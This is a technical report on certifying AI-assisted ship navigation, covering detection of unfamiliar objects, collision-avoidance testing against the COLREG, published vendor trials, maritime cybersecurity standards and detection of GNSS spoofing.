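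The guarantee also requires that the calibration pictures and the pictures in service come from the same mix of conditions. None of the studies reviewed in the road paper calibrated separately for each kind of weather. In the invented results for fishing boats, a threshold that gives a miss rate of 0.4% overall gives 12% in low sun and higher waves. A separate threshold for each condition would solve this, but each condition would need its own large calibration set and an instrument to detect that condition.

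### Recognising what the model has never seen

The ODD requires the module to give no output in unsuitable conditions, and a ship would also benefit from a warning when an unfamiliar object appears on camera. Becktor and colleagues tested several ways to produce this warning. They trained a network on SHIPS, their seven-class collection of vessels and buoys, then gave it pictures from six unrelated collections, including textures, house numbers and indoor scenes. They did the same with CIFAR10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The table shows how many unrelated pictures each method wrongly accepted as familiar when it was set to accept 95% of the familiar ones.

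| Method | CIFAR10 | SHIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 51.7% | 54.7% |
| Network trained with artificial unfamiliar examples | 24.0% | 32.3% |
| The same, run ten times with random parts switched off | 22.9% | 30.6% |
| The same, with the size of the raw outputs normalised in training | 11.9% | 76.3% |

The last method was the best on CIFAR10 and by far the worst on ships, although it still classified 96.7% of the familiar ships and buoys correctly. Becktor and colleagues suspect the cause is the small and uneven SHIPS dataset. An authority should therefore not accept a warning method just because it did well on a standard benchmark, or expect the ordinary accuracy test to reveal that the method has failed.

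Even in the best result on ships, 30.6%, the network accepted nearly a third of the unrelated pictures. A network trained only on cargo ships would probably be worse at flagging a fishing boat as unfamiliar than a house number, because a fishing boat looks quite like a small cargo ship. Because the method is set to accept 95% of familiar vessels, it also raises a needless warning for one in 20 of them, or about two a day on a ship that meets 40 a day.

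Newer maritime work has had better results on an easier problem, detecting abnormal vessel motion. In *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels*, Isaku, Sartaj and Ali (2025) use one model to predict a vessel's motion over the next 60 time steps and another to classify the predicted motion as normal or abnormal. They tested this method on five simulated vessels with faulty sensors, rudder errors and sudden currents. For several vessels, it separated normal from abnormal motion with scores of up to 99%. Such a monitor might warn that the ship is about to roll beyond the camera's limits. However, it uses motion data rather than images, so it cannot warn of an unfamiliar boat, and these experiments did not test it on a real ship.

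*Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility*, published in November 2026, still lists small objects, benchmarks for poor visibility and handling uncertainty when combining sensors among the open problems. If a manufacturer claims that its camera recognises unfamiliar objects, the authority should test this separately. It can ask which vessel types were absent from the training data, film some of them at realistic distances, and count how often the camera reports the vessel, gives a warning or does neither. If the warning makes the ship slow down or brings a person to the screen in time, only the last result is a miss.

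## Testing collision avoidance in simulation and at sea

A ship can navigate unsafely even if its camera passes its accuracy test, because tracking, prediction, the choice of manoeuvre and the steering can each add errors or use up time that the next step needs.

### One late detection, from the camera to the rudder

*Generating Structured Set of Encounters* (Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of standard encounters that DNV made for testing collision-avoidance software. In one of them, another ship approaches from 20° to starboard at 0.8 times the test ship's speed, and the two collide after 12 minutes if neither acts. If the test ship makes 15 knots, they start five nautical miles apart. The test ship has to give way because the other ship is on its starboard side.

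Like the earlier range calculation, this example assumes three minutes for tracking, two for the decision and one for the ship to respond to the rudder. The table compares detection at the start of the encounter with detection delayed three minutes by low sun. It assumes that the test ship turns to starboard instantly and the tanker holds its course.

| | Detected at once | Detected three minutes late |
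|---|---|---|
| First detection | 5 miles | 3.75 miles |
| Track complete | 3.75 miles | 2.5 miles |
| Decision made | 2.9 miles | 1.7 miles |
| Ship starts to turn | 2.5 miles, 6 minutes before collision | 1.25 miles, 3 minutes before collision |
| Closest distance after a 45° turn | 1.06 miles | 0.53 miles |
| Turn needed to pass one mile clear | 43° | 96° |

The delay halves the passing distance and more than doubles the turn. If the planner considers only turns of up to 60°, none of them will keep the ships a mile apart. Yet the detector may have found the tanker in every picture after the third minute, so it would pass a test that measured only whether it ever found the ship.

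Shortening the tracking to make up the time makes the estimate of the tanker's course less accurate, and a small error can change which rule applies. By default, DNV's method treats two ships as head-on if their courses are within 5° of opposite. If a ship approaches from slightly to port, 6° off the opposite course, the encounter is a crossing and the test ship should hold its course. If the tracker underestimates that angle by 2°, the encounter looks head-on and the test ship turns to starboard. Rule 14 of the COLREG requires ships to treat doubtful cases as head-on, but software can do this only if the tracker reports how uncertain its estimate is.

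Even perfect detection does not guarantee a good manoeuvre. In *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements*, Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues (2025) simulated a ferry in one head-on and one crossing encounter. They added random errors to the other ship's position and ran each encounter 1,000 times at each error level. In the crossing encounter, the average closest distance fell from 358 metres with perfect data to about 330 metres with typical errors of 8 metres or more. In the head-on encounter, it fell from 374 metres to about 365, and only with errors above 15 metres. These errors are small for a camera, because a 1° bearing error misplaces a ship by 32 metres at one nautical mile.

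Their more worrying result came from the runs with perfect data. The ferry made about seven course changes of more than 10° in the crossing, although under Rule 8 ships should avoid a succession of small alterations. Løvoll and colleagues attribute this to a weakness in the collision-avoidance algorithm they chose, which a better camera would not fix.

### What the verification and validation plan has to cover

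Verification checks that a system meets its technical requirements, and validation checks that it works safely in real operation. Under IMO's MASS Code, the Submitter's plan for both should consider eight matters. The right-hand column gives examples for the test ship.

| Matter in the Code | Example of a test or rule |
|---|---|
| High-risk functions and components from the risk assessment | Run crossings with fishing boats that the camera reports late |
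| Boundary conditions, safety requirements and constraints | Repeat the tanker crossing at the camera's visibility limit and the ship's top speed |
| Cybersecurity features that protect safety-critical components | Check that the planner rejects data from an unauthorised source |
| Incorrect and unexpected inputs, their sequence and timing | Send the tanker's position ten seconds late, twice, or in the wrong order |
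| Reaction to faults and failures | Switch off a radar halfway through the turn |
| Fail-safe modes and fallback states | Disable both radars and check that the ship slows down and leaves the traffic |
| Operational procedures for the tests | State who may stop a trial, and at what distance |
| No additional hazards from the tests themselves | Make sure that the ship cannot turn towards a real boat to avoid a simulated one |

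Detection errors deserve the most testing effort on a ship with a learned detector, because a missed boat raises no alarm. The tester should delete vessels from the data, delay them, and make them disappear and reappear, using the error patterns the detector showed in its own test.

The plan also needs a timetable with interim reports, and the Code suggests periodic reviews by the Administration and any third-party verifier. The Code does not specify the number of encounters or the pass limits, so the Submitter should set both in advance, as with the camera's accuracy test.

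### From component tests to final approval

A sensible sequence adds one real part at a time, so that each new failure points to what has just changed.

1. **Component tests.** The tester gives the tracker recorded detections and the planner perfect tracks. If the planner makes seven turns with perfect tracks, the fault is in the planner.
2. **Simulation of the whole chain.** Software imitates the sea, the sensors, the ship and the traffic, and the tester runs thousands of encounters.
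3. **Hardware in the loop.** The ship's own computers and network receive simulated sensor signals, and their steering commands go to a simulated ship. This exposes delays that a fast office computer hides.
4. **A real ship among simulated ships.** *Mixed Reality Testing for Maritime Vessels* (2025) describes this arrangement. The researchers tested a collision-avoidance function on collision courses with simulated traffic, which revealed its limitations without endangering the crew.
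5. **Supervised sea trials.** The ship meets real vessels under a provisional certificate.
6. **Final approval.** The Administration decides on the basis of the test reports.

The Administration bases the period and area of a provisional certificate on the arrangements in the plan, so the owner has to choose the trial waters while the ship is still being designed. Before the certificate is issued, the Submitter must update the design documents to reflect the results of simulation and system tests. Under the Code, the trials should have extra protection, such as a different mode of operation from the final one, which for an uncrewed ship could mean having a crew on board.

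Extra protection during sea trials, such as a crew ready to take over, makes the trials safer but their results harder to interpret. If the crew takes over two minutes before a possible collision, the testers can't tell whether the ship would have turned in time. They should record every intervention, then rerun the encounter in the simulator without it. They should also report the interventions, because a lack of collisions is weak evidence of safety if the crew may have prevented them.

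Under the Code, simulation should not replace full-scale testing. A simulated encounter contains only what its makers put in. If they left out spray on the lens or the way the hull slides sideways in a turn, the software can pass every simulated run and still fail at sea in windy weather.

Sea trials are realistic, but they cover few encounters. If a system completes thirty arranged crossings without a failure, its failure rate could still be nearly 10%, by the same calculation as for missed vessels. Testers cannot safely arrange the most dangerous encounters, and they cannot repeat one exactly after a software update. Pedersen and colleagues write that common situations occur in the first months of operation, while rare ones may take 10, 100 or even 1,000 years to occur. The two methods work best together, with the simulator covering the range of encounters and the sea trials checking whether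 the simulator is accurate.

Researchers have often tested ship navigation algorithms very little. *On the Verification and Validation of AI Navigation Algorithms* (Porres, Azimi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 132 papers on these algorithms. In 86, the only test was a simulation of one to 12 scenarios. Three used a real or model boat, and 43 reported no test.

### Turning the COLREG into numbers

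Three measurements cover most of what the COLREG ask of the test ship in the tanker crossing: the closest distance, the time of action and the size of the turn. The closest distance follows from the tanker's position relative to the test ship, *r*, and its relative velocity, *w*:

*Time to closest approach = −(r · w) ÷ |w|²*

*Closest distance = |r + w × time|*

Suppose the test ship is heading north and turns 45° to starboard six minutes before a collision would occur. The tanker is then 0.85 miles east and 2.34 miles north of it. After the turn, the tanker moves west at 19.1 knots and south at 19.0 knots relative to the test ship. The formulas give a closest approach of 1.06 miles, five minutes after the turn.

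The plan then needs a limit for each measurement. The limits here are illustrative:

- **Closest distance:** at least one mile, for the "safe distance" in Rule 8.
- **Time of action:** at least six minutes before the collision, for "ample time" in Rule 8 and "early" in Rule 16.
- **Size of turn:** at least 30° in a single alteration, for a change "large enough to be readily apparent" in Rule 8.

| Turn begins | Turn to starboard | Closest distance | Result |
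|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes before | 45° | 1.06 miles | Pass |
| 3 minutes before | 45° | 0.53 miles | Fails on time and distance |
| 3 minutes before | 96° | 1.0 miles | Fails on time |
| 10 minutes before | 25° | 1.0 miles | Fails on size |

The third run shows why distance alone is a poor test. The ships pass a mile apart, but the tanker's officer has spent three extra minutes unsure whether the other ship has seen the tanker, and may have turned too. Porres and colleagues found that 82% of the papers they reviewed defined safety by the distance or time to closest approach, while only 48% considered the COLREG.

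A complete score also requires checking that the test ship does not cross ahead of the tanker, follow its own turn with several small ones, or turn into the path of a third vessel, and that it avoids rocks. *An approach to establishing evaluation criteria for unmanned surface vessel manoeuvres* scores manoeuvres against Rules 7, 8 and 13 to 18 but leaves out stationary hazards, so software that runs the ship aground could still score well.

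### Where "early" and "good seamanship" resist measurement

The last run in the table fails, although many officers would prefer it to the first because the ship acted four minutes sooner and so needed a smaller turn. Lowering the minimum turn to 25° would let this run pass, but it would also allow a 25° turn made six minutes before collision, which leaves only about 0.6 miles between the ships. The limits for time and turn size depend on each other and on the location. A six-minute limit is reasonable in open water but often impossible to meet in a harbour channel, where ships may meet at a bend.

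Acting "early" also leaves the system less time to be sure that a manoeuvre is needed. If it first detects the tanker 12 minutes before collision and acts at ten minutes, it has two minutes to track the tanker and decide what to do. Software that always turns that soon would sometimes turn for ships that were going to pass clear. Løvoll and colleagues needed a threshold for an "apparent" manoeuvre and chose 10°, which they call somewhat arbitrary. An applicant can also choose a somewhat arbitrary threshold, as long as the Administration agrees to it and the report shows how many runs would have a different result if the threshold changed.

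Good seamanship is even harder to test, because it covers what an experienced officer does when the rules give no clear answer. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the COLREG describe encounters between two ships and give no explicit requirements for meeting several at once. In one of DNV's situations, a ship approaches from each side, and the test ship has to give way to one and hold its course for the other. No single turn meets both requirements. Rule 2 lets a ship depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger, so a ship that breaks Rule 17 in a test may have acted correctly.

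Oliver's *Charting the Course*, a paper on autonomous ships for the Royal Navy, calls the common target of performing at least as well as a master "almost impossible to measure". A panel of experienced masters can still judge individual runs. They should see the tracks without knowing whether software or a person was steering, and rate each one separately. If they agree that a run was poor, it counts as a failure even if it met the numerical limits. If they disagree, the problem may lie in the rule rather than the software. Testers can first use the numerical limits to sort thousands of runs, so that the panel reviews only the borderline ones and a random sample of the rest.

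### DNV's 55 standard encounters

DNV's 55 situations involve five types of encounter: head-on, crossing with a duty to give way, crossing with a duty to hold course, overtaking, and being overtaken. Five situations have one other ship, 15 have two and 35 have three. These counts match the numbers of possible combinations of the five types, so the set is systematic. DNV chose the details from past traffic, interviews with navigators and an analysis of how the rules interact.

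Pedersen and colleagues intend the set for quick "pre-screening". Software that fails any situation goes back for correction and then starts the set again. Passing all 55 shows only that the basic functions work. The set covers power-driven vessels in sight of one another, so it does not test Rule 19, which covers fog, or the duty to keep clear of boats that are fishing. Anyone can download the situations, so a developer can adjust the software until it passes them.

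Bonser, at the Australian Maritime College, proposes a broader set called the AMC Test, with 80 simulator scenarios that include restricted visibility, coastal waters and complex navigation. Pedersen and colleagues criticize a set of 22 situations from 1987 because a small change in speed, course or position can completely change what a system does. The same criticism applies to any fixed set, including the AMC Test. DNV supplies a generator that produces unlimited variations.

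### What Robosys and Accurate have published

Two companies announced successful tests in 2026, and a research institute described the testbed behind one of them.

MARIN, the Maritime Research Institute Netherlands, built its testbed over a year and a half for Singapore's defence technology agency and the Dutch defence organisation COMMIT. MARIN's *Autonomy testbed for USVs* (2026) describes the testbed as a proof of concept that scores safe navigation, COLREG compliance and operational performance. MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* (2026) reported on 9 October that Robosys had tested its navigation software on the testbed in the 55 DNV situations and some harder ones. Accurate received its certificate from the Indian Register of Shipping after sea trials, which the company describes in The Maritime Executive's *Autonomy Firm Accurate Unveils Workboat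 With Collision Avoidance Software* (2026).

| | What was tested | What the announcement gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARIN's testbed, May | Two collision-avoidance systems, in simulation | The three kinds of score; scenarios based on seafarers' judgement and AIS data from two areas | The systems' names, their scores |
| Robosys VOYAGER AI, October | The 55 situations, plus dense AIS traffic, fishing vessels, near-shore, random and expert-made cases, in simulation | The types of scenario, and that MARIN obtained scores | The scores, any failures, the pass limits, the number of extra cases |
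| Accurate ISACA, August | A 13-metre workboat in the Arabian Sea off Karwar | The sensors and the certificate's notation, AUTN 4-R(N) | The number and type of encounters, the distances, any interventions |

The Robosys headline describes the software as validated, but the article beneath it describes a testbed that will be able to validate such systems "once mature". The article also calls the evaluation independent. DNV did define the 55 situations, but Unmanned Systems Technology (2023) reports that MARIN had earlier used Robosys software as the reference for comparing other systems, and in 2020 MARIN and Robosys announced a collaboration with the software as the benchmark. This does not make the scores wrong, but an assessor should ask whether MARIN tuned its measures on the behaviour of Robosys's earlier product.

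Accurate's evidence comes from tests at sea, and a classification society examined it. But a 13-metre boat turns far more quickly than a 200-metre ship, so a buyer who wants the software for a larger vessel needs new trials. Accurate offers the system for retrofits and has also built a 5-metre craft with it.

Companies could publish much more without revealing their code. DNV's *maritime-schema* is a free file format that stores the starting situation, the route the software chose and the simulated movements. With those files, an outsider could recalculate how close the ships came in each simulation. Safety and efficiency should be scored separately, because a system can improve one by worsening the other. Lima, Bisinotto and Tannuri (2025), in *Toward Safe Autonomy at Sea*, found this trade-off when they compared collision-avoidance methods in field trials.

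### Fixed scenarios, AIS records and automated search

Testers can also take encounters from AIS records to test the software in situations that real ships have met, or they can have a program search for encounters that the software handles badly.

| Source of encounters | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | Whether the basics work, and whether an update has broken anything | Developers can tune the software to it |
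| Random selection from AIS records | How often the software fails in ordinary traffic | Most encounters are easy, and boats without transmitters are missing |
| Automated search | Which situations make the software fail | Gives no failure rate |

Another flaw in AIS records is that the ships in them were already avoiding each other. If a tester replaces one ship with the software under test and replays the other, the replayed ship will repeat its recorded turns even if the software has steered its own ship somewhere else. The tester should take only the starting positions and speeds from the records and let a model steer the other ships, with some obeying the COLREG and some not.

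Random selection is also slow, because a failure rate of one in 1,000 again requires about 3,000 encounters. Bolbot and colleagues (2021) reduce the work by sampling many encounters, keeping the hazardous ones and grouping similar ones, so that a few can represent each group. This saves time but can miss a failure that depends on a small difference between encounters in the same group.

Porres and colleagues use a neural network to select encounters that it predicts will be difficult. A simulator runs each encounter, a program scores the run for collision risk and COLREG compliance, and the scores are used to train the network to select better. They generated 6,000 scenarios to test a collision-avoidance system that was itself a neural network, trained by trial and error. Most were "challenging", which they define as situations where the software makes a wrong decision that can lead to a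 near miss or collision. That implies more than 3,000 failures, but the paper does not give an exact count or separate collisions from near misses.

Because the search deliberately looks for difficult cases, this count is not a failure rate at sea. If 400 of the failures involve a ship overtaking while another crosses, the developer can correct that behaviour and search again. An applicant should use all three sources: the fixed set after every software change, the search until it stops finding serious failures, and then a large random sample, which the developer has never seen, to estimate the failure rate.

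### How far to trust the simulator

All of these results depend on the simulator, so it needs to be validated too. Oliver uses an established definition, under which a model is valid if it is accurate enough for its intended purpose within a stated range of conditions. A simulator that is valid for calm, open water may therefore not be valid for a harbour in a gale. Løvoll and colleagues state that the simulator they used has no wind, waves, currents or land. It was adequate for studying position errors, but it could not support an approval.

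Three parts of the simulator need separate checks.

**The ship's motion** is the easiest to check, because the owner can compare simulated and real turns. In the tanker crossing, if the real ship responds to the rudder a minute later than the simulated one, a 45° turn leaves 0.88 miles between the ships instead of 1.06, and the test result changes from pass to fail.

Sensors are harder to test in simulation. In *Aeolus Ocean*, Vekinis and Perantonis (2023) built a simulator that draws the sea by day and night and in different weather, and passes the images to a real object detector. This tests the whole chain from detection to avoidance, including the effects of late detections. They trained the detector partly on synthetic images, so it may perform better in the simulator than at sea. To check this, testers should compare the distances at which the detector first reports real and simulated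 ships of the same size.

Other ships are the hardest part to simulate because their officers react to what they see. No simulator can predict an individual officer's decision, but the spread of simulated behaviour should at least resemble that in recorded traffic.

Approval of a simulator for training does not establish that it is suitable for testing collision avoidance. According to BMT's *New collaboration advances autonomous maritime navigation*, the UK's naval safety authority lets an outside organisation test COLREG behaviour in a type-approved simulator, and uses the report to set a safe operating envelope. Oliver objects that this simulator, REMBRANDT, was designed mainly to train people and runs in real time. At half an hour per encounter, 6,000 encounters would take 125 days of nonstop running. Images that look realistic to a trainee may also lack details that a detector relies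 on.

Comparison with sea trials is the best check on a simulator, but Oliver notes that nobody can repeat a real encounter with the same ships, positions and weather. The tester can instead record a trial and then recreate it in the simulator. This requires the test ship's position, speed, heading and motion; the wind, waves, tide and depth; the camera and radar data; and as much data as possible from the other vessel. The tester also needs to know each instrument's error.

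Suppose the tester recreates 40 trial encounters in the simulator, and the simulated closest distances are too large by 0.05 miles on average, with a standard deviation of 0.08 miles. To be about 97% sure of one real mile, the tester should require a simulated distance of at least 1 + 0.05 + 2 × 0.08 = 1.21 miles. The 45° turn, at 1.06 miles, no longer passes, and the planner would have to turn by about 52°. The simulator's makers must not have used the same 40 encounters to adjust it. The margin also holds only for the conditions in which the trials took place. If every trial was in waves below one metre, the simulated results for two-metre waves still need to be checked in separate trials.

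## Securing navigation equipment and the signals it relies on

Simulated trials usually add random errors to a ship's data. An attacker can choose the error, for example by shifting every position in the same direction or hiding one particular boat. A system that passes its accuracy and collision-avoidance tests may therefore fail when someone tampers with its data.

### What an attacker can reach

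| Target | What interference can do | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| GNSS | Jamming drowns the satellite signals, so the receiver has no position. Spoofing imitates them, so it reports a wrong one | Comparison with radar, visual bearings and dead reckoning |
| AIS | A transmitter can announce a ship that does not exist, or a false position for one that does | Radar echo and camera picture |
| Charts and software updates | A false update can remove a rock from the chart or replace a program | Digital signatures and control of USB sticks |
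| Bridge network | An intruder can send false bearings or block real ones | Separate network zones, gateways and monitoring |
| Link to shore | An attacker can cut it, delay it or give orders through it | Authentication, a second route and a fallback state |
| Model and training data | Altered pictures can hide a boat, and corrupted data can teach the network to overlook one | Records of origin, checksums and a second kind of sensor |

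An attacker can interfere with GNSS or AIS without boarding the ship, because most receivers do not check who sent a signal. The other attacks usually require access to a network, a supplier or a dataset.

The hypothetical camera takes in only video, so jamming does not stop it from recognising ships. Its output is easier to attack because it sends bearings as NMEA 0183 messages, which include a checksum to detect transmission errors but no proof of the sender. Any device on the same line could send false bearings in the same format, and a route planner could not distinguish them from the camera's.

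### What the cybersecurity standards require

The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) sets the main cybersecurity requirements for new ships. Its *UR E26* (2022) covers the ship as a whole, and the companion UR E27 covers the systems on board. Both aim for cyber resilience, which MarineLink's *ClassNK Issues Guide on Cyber Resilience of Ships* (2024) describes as the ability to make cyber incidents rarer and limit their effects. Two IEC standards deal specifically with navigation equipment and its networks. Shipping companies can also use IMO's *Guidelines on maritime cyber risk management* (2026).

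| Document | Version | Who has to act | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| UR E26 | Revision 1, November 2023 | Shipyard and owner | An inventory of computer systems, separate network zones, monitoring, and plans for response and recovery |
| UR E27 | Revision 1, September 2023 | Equipment maker | User identification, protection against malicious code, event logs, backups and a secure development process |
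| IEC 63154 | First edition, 2021 | Maker of navigation or radio equipment | Laboratory tests of logins, USB ports, data files and software maintenance |
| IEC 61162-460 | Third edition, 2024 | Makers and installers of navigation networks | Controlled switches and gateways, limits on traffic, and monitoring |
| IMO guidelines | Revision 4, 28 May 2026 | Mainly the shipping company | Named responsibility, risk assessment, and minimum controls for protection, detection, response and recovery |

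The two IACS requirements apply to ships whose owners signed the building contract on or after 1 July 2024. ABS's *IACS UR E26 and E27* says that IACS had planned to start six months earlier, then revised both texts after industry comments. For existing ships, ABS has offered an optional notation based on E26 since June 2025. A company that fits a camera to a ten-year-old cargo ship may therefore face no binding cybersecurity requirement from its classification society. The owner can still ask the camera's maker for E27 evidence in the purchase contract.

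For navigation and radio systems, a classification society may accept IEC 61162-460 in place of E27's list of security functions, as long as the ship meets E26. This option suits the hypothetical camera because a controlled network can restrict which devices send bearings, even though the messages carry no proof of origin.

IMO's guidelines are recommendations, but they describe the controls they list as a minimum. These controls include separating the systems that control machinery from office systems, blocking unauthorised USB sticks and checking the security of suppliers. The guidelines include autonomous ships in their list of systems at risk. The MASS Code's footnotes still cite Revision 3 of the guidelines, although IMO approved Revision 4 at the session that adopted the Code, so an applicant should work from the newer text.

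None of the five documents contains a test of how a machine-learning model behaves. A laboratory could check the camera's passwords, logs and update process without testing it on any images of boats. The standards protect the model as a file, but an intact file may contain a model trained on corrupt data. A secure bridge network also cannot correct a false signal that enters through the ship's own antenna.

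### GNSS interference in 2025 and 2026

The official record of satellite navigation interference in the Strait of Hormuz comes largely from the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), a naval centre that informs merchant ships. Steamship Mutual's *Important GNSS Interference* reprints JMIC's note of 19 May 2025 on interference that lasted several hours. It affected GPS, Galileo and GLONASS, the American, European and Russian satellite systems, so switching between them would not have helped. JMIC's *Update 006* (2025) placed the source of the June interference near the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas. Six days later, JMIC's *Update 012* (2025) reported persistently higher levels of interference across a larger part of the region. On 24 September 2026, during the conflict that had begun in February, JMIC (2026) still listed recurring interference in the Gulf.

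The ship counts come mostly from companies that analyse AIS data. Port Technology's *GPS jamming disrupts hundreds of vessels in Strait of Hormuz* cites the tracking company Windward's average of 970 affected ships a day in mid-June 2025. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* reports roughly 1,100 affected ships in 2026, with some shown at airports and one cluster over a nuclear power plant. Harding's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026) gives a figure of up to 1,000 affected ships a day in November and reports that companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation.

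These figures cannot all refer to ships passing through the strait. UKMTO, the British navy's reporting centre for merchant ships, counted only 39 complete transits in a week in early August, about 4% of the level before the conflict (*Voluntary Reporting Area Overview*, 2026). Many of the affected ships were probably at anchor or waiting in the Gulf, where more than 1,500 vessels were stranded in May, according to IMO.

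Interference also damages the data that people use to measure it. In September, JMIC compared independent tracking data, which showed fewer than ten ships passing in each direction, with US naval data, which showed about 30 transits a day. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) describes the opposite error, an Iranian tanker with no earlier track that signalled an unlikely voyage past the US blockade. Anyone who takes encounter rates or test scenarios from AIS records should leave out periods of interference or check them against another source.

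In a survey by the UK's Royal Institute of Navigation, 212 of 271 respondents had experienced GNSS interference, according to Shipping Telegraph's *Mapping GNSS interference on shipping from the Black Sea to the Gulf*. In the Persian Gulf, more than half of the episodes lasted many hours or over a day. About 27% of respondents were not confident that their systems could easily detect GNSS spoofing, and 36% had little confidence in detecting false AIS data. The respondents were not a random sample, since 61% served on tankers and people who had experienced interference were probably more likely to reply. Still, the long episodes matter for an automated ship because a fallback state that is safe for 20 minutes may not be safe for a day.

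The problem extends beyond the Gulf. In January 2026, Iceland and 13 other European countries, including the Baltic and North Sea coastal states, wrote to the shipping community about the risk. The *Letter to International Maritime Community on the safety and security risks* (Iceland's Ministry of Infrastructure, 2026) also reminds ships and flag states of their treaty obligations.

### Two accidents and an uncertain cause

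The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground south of Jeddah on 10 May 2025. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* reports that the ship's AIS track showed abnormal positions before the grounding. gCaptain published an analysis by the tracking company Pole Star Global, which attributed stray positions to likely interference. It also noted that UKMTO had received several reports of interference in the Red Sea the day before.

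This evidence makes spoofing plausible, but it does not show what position the officers saw, whether they compared it with the radar, or why the ship left its route. BIMCO, a shipowners' association, writes only that a container ship "allegedly" grounded after spoofing. These accounts are based on tracking data, and none cites a finding by accident investigators.

The tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided at night on 17 June 2025, while JMIC was reporting interference in the region. A few days earlier, *Front Eagle*'s broadcast position had appeared on land in Iran, according to gCaptain's *Strait of Hormuz Shipping Holds Steady Despite Tanker Collision, Widespread Electronic Jamming*. But in a preliminary statement, the energy ministry of the United Arab Emirates attributed the collision to a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision,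 Fires, Grounding* leaves the primary cause open and mentions that the ships may have collided because both altered course to avoid each other.

An applicant should therefore not use either accident to estimate how often spoofing causes casualties, but both make good test scenarios. A tester can give the navigation system a false position near a shoal, or corrupt the AIS data of a tanker approaching at night, and see what the ship does.

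### Catching a position that drifts

A slow drift in a ship's reported position is more dangerous than a large error, which is easy to catch. Windward put the average position jump in early 2025 at 6,300 kilometres, according to gCaptain, and software can reject such a jump at once because no ship moves that fast.

Suppose a ship is heading north at 14 knots on automatic track control and should pass one nautical mile west of a beacon on a rock. A spoofer shifts the ship's GNSS position west by half a metre a second. The autopilot corrects for this as it would for a current, steering about 4° to the right. The chart display shows the ship on its track, but the ship is actually moving sideways towards the rock and after ten minutes is 300 metres off its track.

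By then, the beacon is directly east of the planned track, and a lighthouse lies three miles ahead, in line with the track.

| Check | If GNSS were right | Actual result | Normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar range to the beacon | 1,852 m | 1,552 m | Up to 56 m |
| Visual bearing of the lighthouse | 0° | 3.1° to the left | Up to 1° |
| Dead reckoning from compass and speed log | On the track | 300 m east of it | About 300 m in a one-knot current |

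IMO's 2004 radar standard allows a range error of 30 metres or 1% of the range scale, whichever is greater, which gives 56 metres on a three-mile scale. The drift exceeds that range error in just under two minutes and the bearing error in a little over three minutes.

The choice of landmark matters as much as the choice of instrument. The bearing of the beacon would hardly reveal the drift, because the ship is moving towards it. The range to the lighthouse, which changes by only eight metres, would hardly reveal the drift either. The software therefore needs landmarks in at least two directions, or both the range and the bearing of one.

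Dead reckoning, which calculates a position from heading and speed through the water, cannot distinguish the spoofing from a real one-knot current to the west. It is most useful for catching faster drifts and in the open sea, where there are no landmarks but usually more room. Admiralty (2025), the UK's official chart publisher, recommends using it with manual fixes, radar overlaid on the chart, and depth checks. Depth checks help only where the seabed slopes enough for the depth to change noticeably over 300 metres.

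Software can repeat the comparison every minute, but it needs an alarm threshold. The table assumes that the normal differences between GNSS and radar follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 metres, and that each minute's error is independent of the others.

| Threshold | Drift reaches it after | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 2 minutes | 66 a day |
| 90 m | 3 minutes | 4 a day |
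| 120 m | 4 minutes | One in 11 days |
| 150 m | 5 minutes | One in 3 years |

The threshold should depend on the width of safe water. If the ship has 200 metres to spare, a threshold of 120 metres leaves 80 metres for the response. At a drift of half a metre a second, the operator or the software has about 160 seconds to stop relying on GNSS and correct the course. A slower drift takes longer to trigger the alarm, but the ship is still about 120 metres off course when it does.

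If the software raises the alarm only after two successive differences above 90 metres, false alarms fall to about one every three months, and it still reacts after about four minutes. This again assumes that the errors are independent. If the chart shows the beacon 40 metres from its true place, every comparison contains the same error, and the rule reduces false alarms by much less. The owner should record the differences on the intended route for several weeks before choosing a threshold.

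### Instruments that fail together

Agreement between instruments is good evidence that they are correct only if they can fail separately. Two GNSS receivers on one ship can both accept the same false signal, so their agreement doesn't show that the position is right. It can, however, reveal a false signal if their antennas are far apart. If one antenna is at the bow and the other is 150 metres away at the stern, their positions should differ by 150 metres, but a single false transmitter will tend to give both the same position. Software can detect this if it compares the two positions before averaging them.

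Some equipment that seems to have nothing to do with satellites is also connected to GNSS. The Royal Institute of Navigation's statement, reproduced in RNT Foundation's *GNSS Interference in Maritime* (2026), lists radar, radios, speed logs and ships' clocks among the systems with unnecessary GNSS connections. In its survey, 51% of respondents reported effects on radar. A modern radar may take its speed over the ground, chart overlay or time from GNSS, although its echoes do not depend on it. According to UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference*, GPS also synchronises onboard clocks and radar equipment.

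Seafarers have known about GPS failures for years. Maritime Professional's *Safety Alert* (2016) describes several ships that lost GPS on leaving a port, along with speed data for the gyrocompass and the radar's collision-avoidance functions. The crews continued safely using a basic radar picture, a magnetic compass and landmarks. After a similar event, a captain quoted by Nautilus Telegraph (2018) recommended supplying the radar with speed data from the ship's log, which keeps the picture steady when GPS fails.

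Even the visual bearing in the drift example may depend on GNSS. A ship's own motion pulls a gyrocompass slightly away from north, and the correction needs speed and latitude, which often come from GNSS. For a ship heading north at 14 knots at 55° latitude, the correction is about 1.6°. A mariner discussing *The Impacts of GNSS Interference on Maritime Safety* on the gCaptain forum says the error without the correction is typically less than 2°. At three miles, 1.6° is about 150 metres, so a missing correction could hide the first five minutes of the drift. On many ships, the crew can avoid this by entering the correction manually.

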